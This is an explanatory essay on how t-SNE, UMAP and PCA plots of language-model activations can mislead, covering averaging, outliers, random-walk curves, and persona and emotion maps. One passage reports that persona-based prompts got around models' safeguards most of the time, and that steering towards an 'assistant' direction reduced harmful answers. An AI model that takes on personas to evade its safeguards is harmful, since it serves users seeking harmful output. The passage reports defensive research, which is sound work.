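Real groups can also fail to appear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In a round high-dimensional cloud, two typical points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them all together.

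A theorem covers the extreme case of perplexity 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts. In that case, adding one point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no groups. No one would normally use that setting, but the experiment shows that the effect also occurs at ordinary ones. The experiment also suggests that an overall average of activation vectors should not go into the same t-SNE run as the individual vectors. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, although several could change the shape of its clusters.

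The team also used a language model, RoBERTa, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points, each an average of a cluster centre and a mix of random articles, halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop, because t-SNE blended them into the existing clusters.

Another theorem limits how far t-SNE can separate an outlier from the other points. If there are many points and the others have a diameter of at least 1 in the plot, the gap between them and the outlier can't be wider than about 3.3 times that diameter, however far away the outlier is in the data. This is because each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, so even a remote point must have neighbours. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a test on 5,050 financial transactions,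 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE would probably also make the enormous first-token vectors of language models look unremarkable.

If an expected group is missing from the plot, the neighbour graph can help explain why. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) calculate two measures for each point: the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label, and the share of points with that label that it links to. If most of the weight goes to points with other labels, the layout step can't recover the group. If the graph connects the group well but the plot scatters it, the layout step caused the problem. As the neighbourhood grows, the first measure tends to fall and the second tends to rise, so a single value of k or perplexity may not suit every group.

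### Splits in continuous data

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, showed how t-SNE pulls overlapping groups apart. They drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and ran t-SNE. Then they held the layout fixed and calculated where t-SNE would place a new point as it moved in a straight line from one cloud's centre to the other's. The point stayed in the first cluster until 47% of the way and had jumped to the second by 48%. Near the midpoint, the loss has two minima, one in each cluster. Points that really lie between the groups therefore end up at the edge of one cluster or the other, so a reader can't tell from the plot that they are ambiguous.

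The team found the same pattern in real neural network activations when they plotted an image classifier's internal vectors with t-SNE. Images for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain landed in well-separated clusters. Some pictures of textures, a type absent from the classifier's training data, landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

Low perplexity causes a different kind of split. At a perplexity of 5, the loss has many small local minima where points get stuck, forming small clumps at arbitrary places. Increasing the perplexity removes most of these clumps but doesn't prevent every false split. In one test with 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, t-SNE split the sheet in two at a perplexity of 150. Liu and colleagues report similar distortions in other neighbour embeddings. Gunaratne and colleagues give an example for UMAP,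 which drew their five nested spheres as separate blobs, so the plot didn't show that one sphere encloses another.

The method of Liu and colleagues assumes that one extra point barely changes the rest of the layout. When they deleted single points from four datasets, the layout changed by only 3 to 7% on average. The experiment with the added mean seems to contradict this assumption, but the deleted points were ordinary, whereas the mean lies at the centre of a high-dimensional cloud and is a neighbour of almost every other point.

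### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells use t-SNE and UMAP plots heavily and have argued about them more than anyone else. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared two-dimensional plots with the original data for several datasets, mostly of mouse cells. They made the plots in the usual way, applying PCA and then t-SNE or UMAP.

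For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no cells in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 cells. For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by distance, and the correlation between the plot and data rankings was at most 0.4. The ratio between the largest and smallest distance within small groups of cells grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

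Chari and Pachter found that changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 made some populations appear in only one of two conditions, or removed the difference. When they used a UMAP layout fitted to real cells to place points of uniform noise, the noise took on a structure like that of the cells. Plotting held-out points is therefore a much weaker test for UMAP than for linear maps, where it works well.

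They trained a neural network to arrange cells in any chosen shape, most famously an elephant, while preserving the original distances as well as possible. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and they concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, responded only to this argument. They reproduced the scores but objected that both measure how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to do. They instead checked how often a cell's type could be predicted from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. Accuracy was over 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of the true nearest neighbours, while the elephant kept less than 5%. The cell types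 came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

The reply refutes the claim that these plots are no more faithful than an elephant-shaped plot, but it does not refute Chari and Pachter's other measurements. It supports one of them, since no method kept more than 40% of the true nearest neighbours. A cell's neighbours in the plot are therefore usually of the right type but often not its nearest neighbours in the full data. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are uninformative, but it is also the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. The exaggerated groups in the simulation were real, but those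 in a plot of a new dataset may not be.

Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and should not be used for further calculations, but they disagree about exploration. Chari and Pachter call the plots counterproductive for it, whereas Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that other methods then test. Irizarry (2024) also considers UMAP powerful for exploration, despite titling his piece *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*. Lause and colleagues seem right, as long as the hypotheses are tested in the full space.

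Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and describe misuse of t-SNE and UMAP in visual analytics as increasingly common. Their main example is reading relationships between clusters from the distances in the plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* finds that biologists, chemists, physicists and business researchers use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They use the plots both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, sometimes in ways that could lead to spurious interpretations.

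### A conclusion about a language model

In 2025, Ning and colleagues concluded, partly from a UMAP plot of individual vectors, that the attention and MLP outputs of a language model occupy different regions. Their PCA plots provide a partial check in the full space, but only for averages, which can be far apart even if the individual vectors overlap. The UMAP plot can't rule out overlap, because neighbour embeddings can turn overlapping groups into separate clusters. A stronger check would be to train a linear classifier on the full vectors from some passages and test it on others, or to count how many of each vector's nearest neighbours come from the other type of output.

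### What they do better than PCA

t-SNE and UMAP are better than PCA at showing many groups at once. The centroids of ten equidistant clusters vary equally in nine directions, and a flat PCA plot can show only two of these, which hold 22% of the variance between the centroids. In the example from Coda and colleagues, PCA drew the ten clusters largely on top of one another. t-SNE separated them and placed some in a ring around the others, although that arrangement means nothing. t-SNE can separate the clusters because it computes neighbour probabilities from all the dimensions before drawing the plot.

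Earlier proofs cited by Bergam and colleagues support this use, showing that t-SNE displays sufficiently well-separated, round clusters as separate. The single-cell data also support it. In the comparison by Lause and colleagues, two-dimensional PCA plots fell below the same 62% and 5% limits as the elephant. For a first look at unlabelled activations that may contain a dozen groups, t-SNE or UMAP is therefore likely to suggest more of them than PCA. PCA is still better for finding outliers or judging how wide a gap is.

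## What does averaging before projection hide?

In the maps of personas and emotions, each dot is an average over many responses or stories. Averaging before fitting the projection, or pre-aggregation, removes most of the differences between texts in the same category. Each category then appears as a single, well-separated dot, and a few components can explain most of the variance among the averages. The individual texts may still vary mainly in other directions, and an average can lie far from every text that went into it.

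### Between-group and within-group variance

Let x be a vector in some group, g the centroid of that group and c the mean of all the vectors. The vector's deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

x − c = (g − c) + (x − g)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all the vectors gives the variance. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from a group's own centroid add up to zero, which leaves

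total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

If one group has the values 1 and 5 and another has 7 and 11, the centroids are 3 and 9 and the overall mean is 6. The between-group variance is 9 and the within-group variance is 4, which add up to the total variance of 13. The same identity holds for covariance matrices, and therefore along every direction in the space.

Averaging preserves the between-group part and shrinks the within-group part. The mean of m independent vectors has 1/m of their variance, so centroids computed from m vectors each have a variance of about

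between-group variance + (within-group variance) / m

Suppose the between-group variance is 10, the within-group variance is 90, and each group has 1,000 vectors. Group differences then account for 10% of the variance among individual vectors, but 99% of the variance among the centroids (10 out of 10.09). If three components explain 80% of the variance among the centroids, a caption can correctly report 80%, but the group differences in the plot account for only 8% of the variance among individual vectors.

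Individual vectors plotted on the same three axes would also show some within-group variation. If that variation is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, it adds less than 0.1 units to the plotted spread. If the three axes capture a tenth of it, it adds 9 units, and more than half of the plotted spread comes from differences within groups.

The division by m assumes that the vectors in a group vary independently. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging reduces the within-group part only to (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m of its original size. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 1,000, it falls from 90 to 9.1, and more samples cannot bring it below 9. In the persona study, the 1,200 responses for a role came from only five instructions, so an oddity in the wording of one instruction affects 240 responses. Averaging reduces the effect of such oddities by a factor of about five.

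Dots in the same plot can also differ in reliability. With the variances in the example, averaging ten responses, the minimum in the persona study, would leave noise of 9, while averaging 1,200 would leave 0.075. A dot may therefore be at the edge of a map because few responses passed the filter. Marker sizes or error bars could show each dot's reliability.

### How much three components explain when there are few groups

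After centring, k centroids add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others. They therefore span at most k − 1 dimensions, however wide the model is. If they are equidistant, with no further structure, three principal components explain 3/(k − 1) of their variance.

| Number of groups | Components available | Share of the first three if the centroids are equidistant |
|---|---|---|
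| 4 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 5 | 60% |
| 7 | 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 11 | 27% |
| 64 | 63 | 4.8% |
| 171 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 399 | 0.8% |

An explained variance of 50% is therefore no evidence of structure for seven centroids, such as one for each weekday, though it would be remarkable for 171 emotion centroids.

Equidistance is a lenient baseline because it assumes that leftover noise varies equally in all directions, while real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If texts were sorted at random into many groups of m texts, the covariance of the group averages would have the same shape as the covariance of the individual texts and be about 1/m as large. So if three directions hold 40% of the variance among individual texts, three components will hold about 40% of the variance among these meaningless averages. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the averages gives a baseline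 that accounts for the unequal variation.

### Averages that lie far from their members

The centroid of points on a ring is in the empty middle of the ring. Similarly, the centroid of a group with two separate parts can fall in the gap between them. Suppose half of group P is at (−5, 0) and half at (5, 0), and all of group Q is at (0, 1). The two centroids are 1 apart, so a plot of averages would show P and Q close together, but every member of P is 5.1 away from Q. An average over sentences about river banks and savings banks could fall in such a gap.

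In high dimensions, even a single round cloud can have a centroid that is far from all its vectors. If the within-group variance of 90 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a vector is about √90, or 9.5, from its centroid, and nearly all the vectors are between 9.2 and 9.8 away. Two centroids are typically only √20, or 4.5, apart. Two vectors are about 13.4 apart if they belong to the same group and 14.1 apart if they don't, so even when the plotted centroids are clearly separated, vectors from different groups are only about 5% farther apart than vectors from the same group.

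Like the two distant clouds in the discussion of t-SNE, these groups are still easy to separate along the line between their centroids, where the gap of 4.5 is 30 times each group's standard deviation. If the same within-group variation were confined to ten directions, including the one between the centroids, the standard deviation along that line would be 3, and only 77% of the vectors would fall on their own side of the midpoint. Because the centroids and total variances are the same in both cases, neither the plot of averages nor the 8% figure can establish how well a model distinguishes individual texts. Measuring that requires testing a classifier on new texts.

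### The map of personas

Lu and colleagues made persona maps for three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A second model graded the responses, separating those that fully assumed a role from those that played along but still identified as an AI. A role with at least ten responses of each kind received two averages, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so the 275 roles gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Splitting roles this way probably strengthens PC1, because a role's two averages differ in how far the model keeps its assistant identity, which is how the researchers interpret PC1.

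Explaining 70% of the variance among these averages took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, so the three-dimensional plots show less than 70% of it in every model. Equidistant averages would have needed more than 260 components, so the roles have considerable structure.

The persona components explained much less of the variation in activations in ordinary conversation, between 19.4% and 33.6% across 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Nobody assigned roles in those chats and the model mostly stayed in its default persona, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate between-group from within-group variance. Judging by the sample size, each response was probably averaged into one vector, which would leave variation between tokens out of this total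 too. If the figures refer to the same 4 to 19 components, they are still high for so few directions, since 19 random directions in a space of 4,096 or more dimensions would explain less than 0.5% of the variation on average.

The default assistant's position is good evidence for the interpretation of PC1, because the team left its vector out of the PCA. They projected it afterwards and measured its position on each of the first ten components, on a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1. It was within 0.03 of one end on PC1 and at least 0.27 from either end on the other nine.

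To compare the models, the team measured how closely each role's vector aligned with a component, then correlated these values between pairs of models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two | Roles at the two ends in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | *ghost*, *hermit* / *reviewer*, *consultant* |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 | *swarm*, *hive* / *teenager*, *comedian* |
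| PC3 | 0.56 | near zero | *idealist*, *evangelist* / *robot*, *mathematician* |

The team describes PC2 as running from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, and from informal to systematic in Gemma. Their names for PC3 differ for each model and end in question marks. A low correlation doesn't prove that a model lacks a distinction, since two components with similar variance can rotate into each other. Comparing the spaces spanned by the first three components would show how much the models share. The same axis may measure different things in two persona maps, even though the plots look alike.

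High agreement between the models also needs careful interpretation, because all three received the same roles, instructions and questions, and the same judge filtered their answers. For Gemma, the team also fed the chat model's responses to the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, and found nearly identical components. They take this as a sign that the axes exist before assistant training. But both versions processed the same text, so components that depend on its style or subject would also match.

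Steering is a test that doesn't rely on the plot. Lu and colleagues added multiples of the Assistant Axis to the residual stream at every token in a middle layer. They used 50 roles close to the assistant end of the axis, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, which the models usually played while still calling themselves an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" When steered away from the assistant, Qwen often invented a human past, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

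Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safeguards. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Interventions using PC1 worked about as well as those using the Assistant Axis, so the main direction found from averages does influence individual responses. The experiments didn't test PC2 or PC3, the other two named axes in the plot. The team acknowledges that it interpreted the other components mainly by which roles and traits align with them, and that understanding them properly would require steering.

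The single dot for the default assistant, an average over 240 prepared questions, also hides how the assistant's position varies with the conversation. In the study's simulated conversations, responses stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted a response's position on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77.

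### The map of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. Using the same topics for every emotion controls for topic better than averaging alone. Suppose each vector is the sum of an overall mean, an emotion effect, a topic effect, and a remainder. After averaging, the topic effects add the same amount to every emotion's centroid, so subtracting the mean across emotions removes them completely. Only the remainder shrinks gradually as the number of stories grows.

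The persona study used the same questions for every role, which would give it this advantage too, but it dropped failed responses. If a role's failed responses were mostly to technical questions, the remaining responses cover an unusual mix of questions, and the role's average will partly reflect that mix.

Averaging keeps anything that regularly accompanies a category. If sad stories mention funerals more often than happy ones, the average for sadness includes funerals, no matter how many stories go into it. To reduce such confounds, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, enough to cover half of its variance. They report that this smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation but didn't change the qualitative findings, and they expect some confounds remain.

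The removal affects the percentages in the plot because differences between emotions along the removed directions no longer count towards the total variance. If those directions had held 20% of the variance among emotions, a component that accounts for 26% of the remaining variance would account for about 21% of the original variance.

In the published map, PC1 explains 26% of the variance and PC2 explains 15%. If the centroids were equidistant, each component would explain 0.6%. PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, while PC2 separates serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, PC1 correlates at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant people rate an emotion) and PC2 correlates at 0.66 with arousal (how intense they rate it). With only 45 emotions, the true PC2 correlation could plausibly be anywhere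 from about 0.45 to 0.80. In some layers, arousal was spread over PC2 and PC3, so a flat plot of the first two components would show only part of it.

The 59% of the variance outside the plane includes most of what distinguishes particular emotions from their neighbours, so two negative, intense emotions can appear close together in the plane and still have quite different vectors. The team's claims about which emotions are similar rely on cosine similarities between the full vectors. Centring makes these slightly negative by default. For k equidistant centroids, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1). If there were only two emotions, the value would always be −1, and any two would look like opposites. With 171, it is only −0.006, so centring alone does not explain the negative similarity between joy and sadness.

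Sofroniew and colleagues call the map a sanity check and don't find it surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words, might reveal a similar structure. That seems right, and it limits what the map can show about Claude in particular. Their stronger evidence comes from steering. They asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and turned its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector closely matched that vector's correlation with the model's original preferences (r = 0.85). This confirms that the averaged vectors matter for behaviour, but it doesn't test PC1 and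 PC2 directly, because the team steered with the vectors of particular emotions.

Averaging over tokens also hides where in a story the emotion occurs. The vectors responded most strongly to passages where a character expresses an emotion or the reader can infer it. If a fifth of the tokens shift by 10 in some direction and the others don't shift, the average shifts by 2, although no token shifts by that amount.

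### Averaging before or after UMAP

With a fixed linear map, averaging and projecting can happen in either order. Each plot coordinate is a weighted sum, and the mean of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the means. For a map P and two vectors a and b,

P((a + b)/2) = (Pa + Pb)/2

This is why Ning and colleagues could fit PCA to individual vectors and average only for display. Projecting the averages with the same PCA axes would have put the dots in the same places. Fitting PCA to the averages instead usually gives different axes, which cause most of the effects described above.

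With UMAP, it matters whether you average before or after projecting, because the layout depends on which points are in the data. Suppose UMAP places half of a group's vectors in a cluster at 0 along one axis and half in a cluster at 10. Averaging these positions puts the group's dot at 5, which could be empty space or the middle of an unrelated cluster. If you average first, UMAP receives only one vector for the group and places it near the closest other averages, so neither of the group's two clusters appears in the plot.

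Sofroniew and colleagues averaged before projecting, so neighbours in their UMAP plot are emotions with similar averages. The plot doesn't show how much individual stories overlap.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* shows a similar-looking plot of six emotions in Llama 3.1 8B beside human ratings of valence and arousal. The caption calls the dots UMAP centroids, which could mean the averaging came before or after the projection. In the underlying paper, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) fitted UMAP to individual vectors and then averaged the resulting coordinates for each emotion.

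Their data came from 2,500 short synthetic stories. After every sentence, they asked the model to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They separately recorded the activation vector at the last token of each sentence, without asking the model anything. For each emotion, they kept the 1,000 highest-rated sentences, with at most three from any story. They then made one UMAP layout from the ratings and another from the activation vectors.

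This order avoids pre-aggregation, but selecting extreme sentences has a comparable effect. The team chose them to mark the outer edges of the space, so ambiguous sentences, which would fill the regions between emotions, had no influence on the layout. The selection can also pull dots together. The procedure as described allows a sentence to be among the top 1,000 for both sadness and fear. If many are, the two averages include many of the same sentences and will tend to be close in any layout, even if the model's geometry isn't the cause.

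Bigelow and colleagues compared the distances between the six dots in the two layouts and found a correlation of 0.92. For six story genres it was 0.89. They also tried an arbitrary set of six concepts, which they expected to have no clear structure, and still found 0.71. Against that baseline, the other two correlations are less impressive. Six dots have only 15 distances between them, and these aren't independent. The team suggests that even the arbitrary concepts are related in the stories, since talking animals and magic often appear together.

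The side-by-side pictures also make the often-cited match with human emotion ratings look more direct than it is. The reported correlation of 0.93 is between human data and the layout made from the model's ratings, while Goodfire's published picture shows the layout made from activations. The two layouts are related, but a model's answers about sadness could match human judgements even if its activations were arranged differently.

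The story plots add the path of a single story through the layout. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. The path matches the plot, starting in a positive region, moving towards the negative emotions, and returning. Such paths show the individual vectors that a map of averages leaves out. The fact that they stay on the manifold is weaker evidence. Chari and Pachter found that a fitted UMAP layout of cells gave structure even to random noise, so a path may appear to follow the manifold because UMAP has few other places to put new points.

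A linear probe provides better support. It predicted the model's ratings from the model's activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, on stories the probe wasn't trained on. Steering also gives some support to the distances. Pushing the model towards sadness raised its ratings for anger too, and across pairs of emotions the size of this side effect correlated with distance in the ratings layout (r = 0.65). In the arbitrary set, distance did not predict the side effects.

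The averages may also mix emotion with position in the story. Bigelow and colleagues coloured a PCA plot of the same activation vectors by sentence number and found that the vectors also reflect how far the story has progressed. If the happiest sentences mostly come at the end and the most fearful in the middle, part of the distance between the happiness and fear averages is due to position. Matching the sentences by position before averaging would separate the two effects.

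### Why researchers average

The main reason to average is that PCA on individual vectors often shows variation unrelated to the question. Take a study of how a model arranges emotions. Suppose that within each emotion, story topic produces a variance of 20 along one direction, and that the largest difference between emotions produces a variance of 5 along another. PC1 of the individual vectors is then topic. Averaging 1,000 vectors per emotion is a simple way to reduce the topic variance to 0.02, and the difference between emotions becomes PC1.

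The resulting plot is supervised even though PCA uses no labels, because the labels determine which vectors go into each average. PCA then finds the directions with the most between-group variance but, unlike linear discriminant analysis, does not account for within-group variance. As with other supervised plots, noise can separate the groups when samples are few. In the example with a within-group variance of 90, the averages of two groups drawn from the same distribution would be about 0.4 apart with 1,000 vectors each and 4.2 apart with ten, close to the real distance of 4.5.

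Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, defend using centroids to study how a model distinguishes values, but caution that individual tokens may not lie near the curve the centroids form.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, averaged over games for a similar reason. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play a game with four buttons, A to D. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for up to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. The team recorded 50 games at a low reasoning setting and 50 at a high one. They expected differences between games to obscure the changes from round to round in a PCA of all the individual vectors. So for each round and button, they averaged the vectors from the games in which the model chose that button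 in that round.

Each PCA used 64 averages, one for each of four buttons in each of 16 rounds, counting the final answer as a round. PC1 explained 27.8% of their variance at the low setting and 19.6% at the high one. The first four components together explained about 64% and 61%, compared with the 6.3% they would explain if the averages were equidistant. Fifty games divided among four buttons give an average of only 12.5 vectors per dot, so these averages are much noisier than those for emotions. Guiomar and colleagues interpret the more even distribution of variance across components at the high setting as a sign of richer changes between rounds. Noise in many directions could also make the distribution more even, and a comparison with equal numbers of games behind every dot would help to rule this out.

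They then projected onto the axes fitted to the averages a single game in which the evidence favours button C at first and A from about round 11. At the high setting, the path starts near the average for C, passes close to B, and stays near A from round 14. At the low setting, it stays near C. They caution that three-dimensional projections can distort the relationships between centroids, and they checked the pattern in every pair of the first four components. More importantly, they determined the nearest centroid from distances in all 2,880 dimensions, so the colours along the path don't depend on the projection.

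The accompanying heat maps can still exaggerate how close the path is to one button. They convert each distance d into a score proportional to exp(−d), so the scores depend only on the differences between distances. With two centroids at distances of 100 and 103, the nearer one would get 95% of the score, though it is only 3% closer.

Averaging over tokens also makes it unclear what these centroids represent. Each vector is a mean over the last five tokens of the model's reasoning, taken from an early layer, where a vector still depends heavily on its token. One published example of low-effort reasoning ends with "Return C." The centroids for A and C may therefore differ mainly because those five tokens contain different letters, and the path from C to A would then reflect the letter the model had just written. A probe trained to predict the choice at one reasoning setting failed at the other,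 which is some evidence against this explanation, since a simple letter detector might have worked at both. However, a constant shift between the two settings could also have made the probe fail. Repeating the analysis with tokens from before the first mention of the chosen letter would test this more directly.

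## Which shapes can come from the method or the data's ordering?

Many of the points in plots of activations come in a definite order, such as the rounds of a game, the positions in a text or the layers of a model. A smooth curve through such points often means very little, because PCA produces smooth curves even from a random walk, and similar ones from almost any data that change gradually. Other shapes are present in the vectors themselves. The best-understood case is the circle of months, which simple statistics of text are enough to produce.

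### The random walk

In a random walk, each point equals the previous one plus a random step. Suppose the walk has n points, every step has length 1, and the space has far more than n dimensions. Independent steps in such a space are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points is the number of steps between them:

|xₛ − xₜ|² = |s − t|

The shortest walk that can turn has three points, for example (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). PCA puts them at −0.71, 0 and 0.71 along PC1, and at 0.24, −0.47 and 0.24 along PC2. Any two perpendicular steps of equal length give this V shape, so a reader can't infer anything about the particular steps from the steady advance along PC1 or the turn at the middle point.

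In longer walks the V becomes a curve. To find its form, it helps that PCA needs only the distances between points. The positions of the n points along a component form a list v with mean zero, and for every point s the list satisfies

−½ Σₜ |s − t| vₜ + constant = λvₛ

where λ is the sum of the squared positions along the component. Now take the second difference of both sides, vₛ₊₁ − 2vₛ + vₛ₋₁, which measures how sharply a list bends at s. As s increases, |s − t| falls steadily until s = t and then rises steadily, so its second difference is 2 at s = t and 0 everywhere else. Only one term of the sum survives:

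λ(vₛ₊₁ − 2vₛ + vₛ₋₁) = −vₛ

Sine and cosine waves have this property, because their bend is always proportional to their value and opposite in sign. The same calculation at the two ends shows that the list must be level there, so only cosines with a whole number of half-waves fit:

vₜ ∝ cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Substituting this into the equation gives λ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)), or about n²/(π²k²) for a long walk. The total over all components is (n² − 1)/6, so component k explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 60.8% for PC1, 15.2% for PC2 and 6.8% for PC3.

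*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives these results and checks them on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and actual curves were almost indistinguishable. A three-dimensional plot of pure noise can therefore have an explained variance of 83%.

The position along component k is proportional to cos(kθ)/k, where θ runs from 0 to π over the walk. Along PC1 the walk goes from one side to the other, along PC2 it goes out and comes back, and along PC3 it changes direction twice. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot of PC1 and PC2 is exactly a parabola. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve.

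Random steps add up to a smooth curve because PCA fits its directions to those same steps. PC1 is a weighted sum of the steps, with weights that change slowly and all have the same sign. Since the steps are perpendicular to one another, each one moves the point forwards along PC1 by an amount proportional to its weight. A second, independent walk projected onto the same axes would hardly move and would look random. Holding out every second point of the *same* walk would not expose the problem, because those points fall on the curve between their neighbours.

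Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also got the curves when the steps varied more in some directions than in others, and when each step carried over part of the previous one. The curves disappear in long sequences if each step also pulls the point back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance. The walk then stops spreading after about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or roughly 50 steps for α = 0.01. Sequences much shorter than this still give the usual curves, but in much longer ones the variance spreads over many components.

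### Layers, tokens and training steps

Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a token's path through the layers is a sum of steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, the path has 33 points, counting the embedding, in 4,096 dimensions. If the updates were unrelated and equally long, a PCA plot of the path would be a parabola that turns at layer 16. An analyst could read this curve as one property that grows steadily with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, even if neither exists. Real updates vary in length and partly line up, so the real curve will differ from this parabola, and only the difference is informative.

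Whether PCA turns a sequence of tokens into waves depends on how much successive vectors have in common. A single token's vector depends heavily on which token it is, so a path from token to token jumps around. Averaging the vectors at each position over many passages removes most of the jumps and leaves whatever changes slowly along the text. PCA bends this kind of data into waves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saved the parameters of an image classifier, ResNet-50, at each of 1,500 successive steps from the middle of its training. PCA plots of these parameters strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along PC1, a sign that the parameters also moved in a consistent direction. The classifier eventually reached 71% accuracy on held-out images, so a model can be learning even when its path looks like a random walk. The slight curve in the six training-stage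 centroids of Krasheninnikov and colleagues needs no special explanation, because six points from an ideal random walk would also lie on a parabola.

Turning points can still be meaningful. Suppose a model passes through three states during training, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1), and 80 of its 100 saved checkpoints are at A, 10 at B and 10 at C. In the plane of PC1 and PC2, PCA places A at (−0.22, 0.03), B at (0.61, −0.52) and C at (1.16, 0.32). The turn is at B, a real stage that the model reaches after 80% of training, whereas a steady random walk would have turned halfway through.

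Refitting PCA to different stretches of the sequence helps distinguish the two cases. A random walk turns near the middle of whatever stretch the analyst plots, so the turn is near checkpoint 50 for all 100 checkpoints and near checkpoint 30 for the first 60. In the example with stages, leaving out the last five checkpoints moves the middle but not the turn. A graph of the distance between successive checkpoints would also show the two jumps, without PCA.

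A suitable null model for such a path reverses each real step with probability one half, adds the steps up again and repeats the PCA. This preserves the length of every step and the directions in which steps tend to vary, but removes any consistent heading. Shuffling the points is the wrong comparison because it also destroys the path's smoothness, so an ordinary random walk would look highly significant beside its shuffled versions.

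### Horseshoes

The effect occurs whenever the distance between points grows more slowly than their separation in the order, even if the steps aren't random. For example, three consecutive points with a distance of 1 between neighbours lie on a line if the ends are 2 apart. If the ends are only 1.5 apart, the middle point sits 0.66 away from the line between them. A long sequence whose distances grow this way bends into an arch or a horseshoe.

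*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) found that in a three-dimensional plot of votes from the 2005 United States House of Representatives, the Democrats formed one horseshoe and the Republicans another. The data covered 669 roll calls and the 401 members who had voted in at least 90% of them. The distance between two members was the share of votes on which they disagreed, adjusted so that large distances counted for less. PCA on the raw votes gave a similar picture.

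Their explanation is a model in which politics has one dimension. Members are spaced evenly along a line from left to right, and each bill has a cut-point at a random place on the line. Two members vote differently when the cut-point falls between them, so the share of bills on which they disagree equals their distance along the line.

The model also explains the PCA picture. If a yes vote is coded as ½ and a no vote as −½, each disagreement adds 1 to the squared distance between two members' voting records. The squared distance is therefore proportional to their separation on the line, as in a random walk, and PCA produces the same cosines. In this model, PC2 separates moderates from extremists only as a by-product of members' positions on the line, though a reader could mistake it for a second political dimension.

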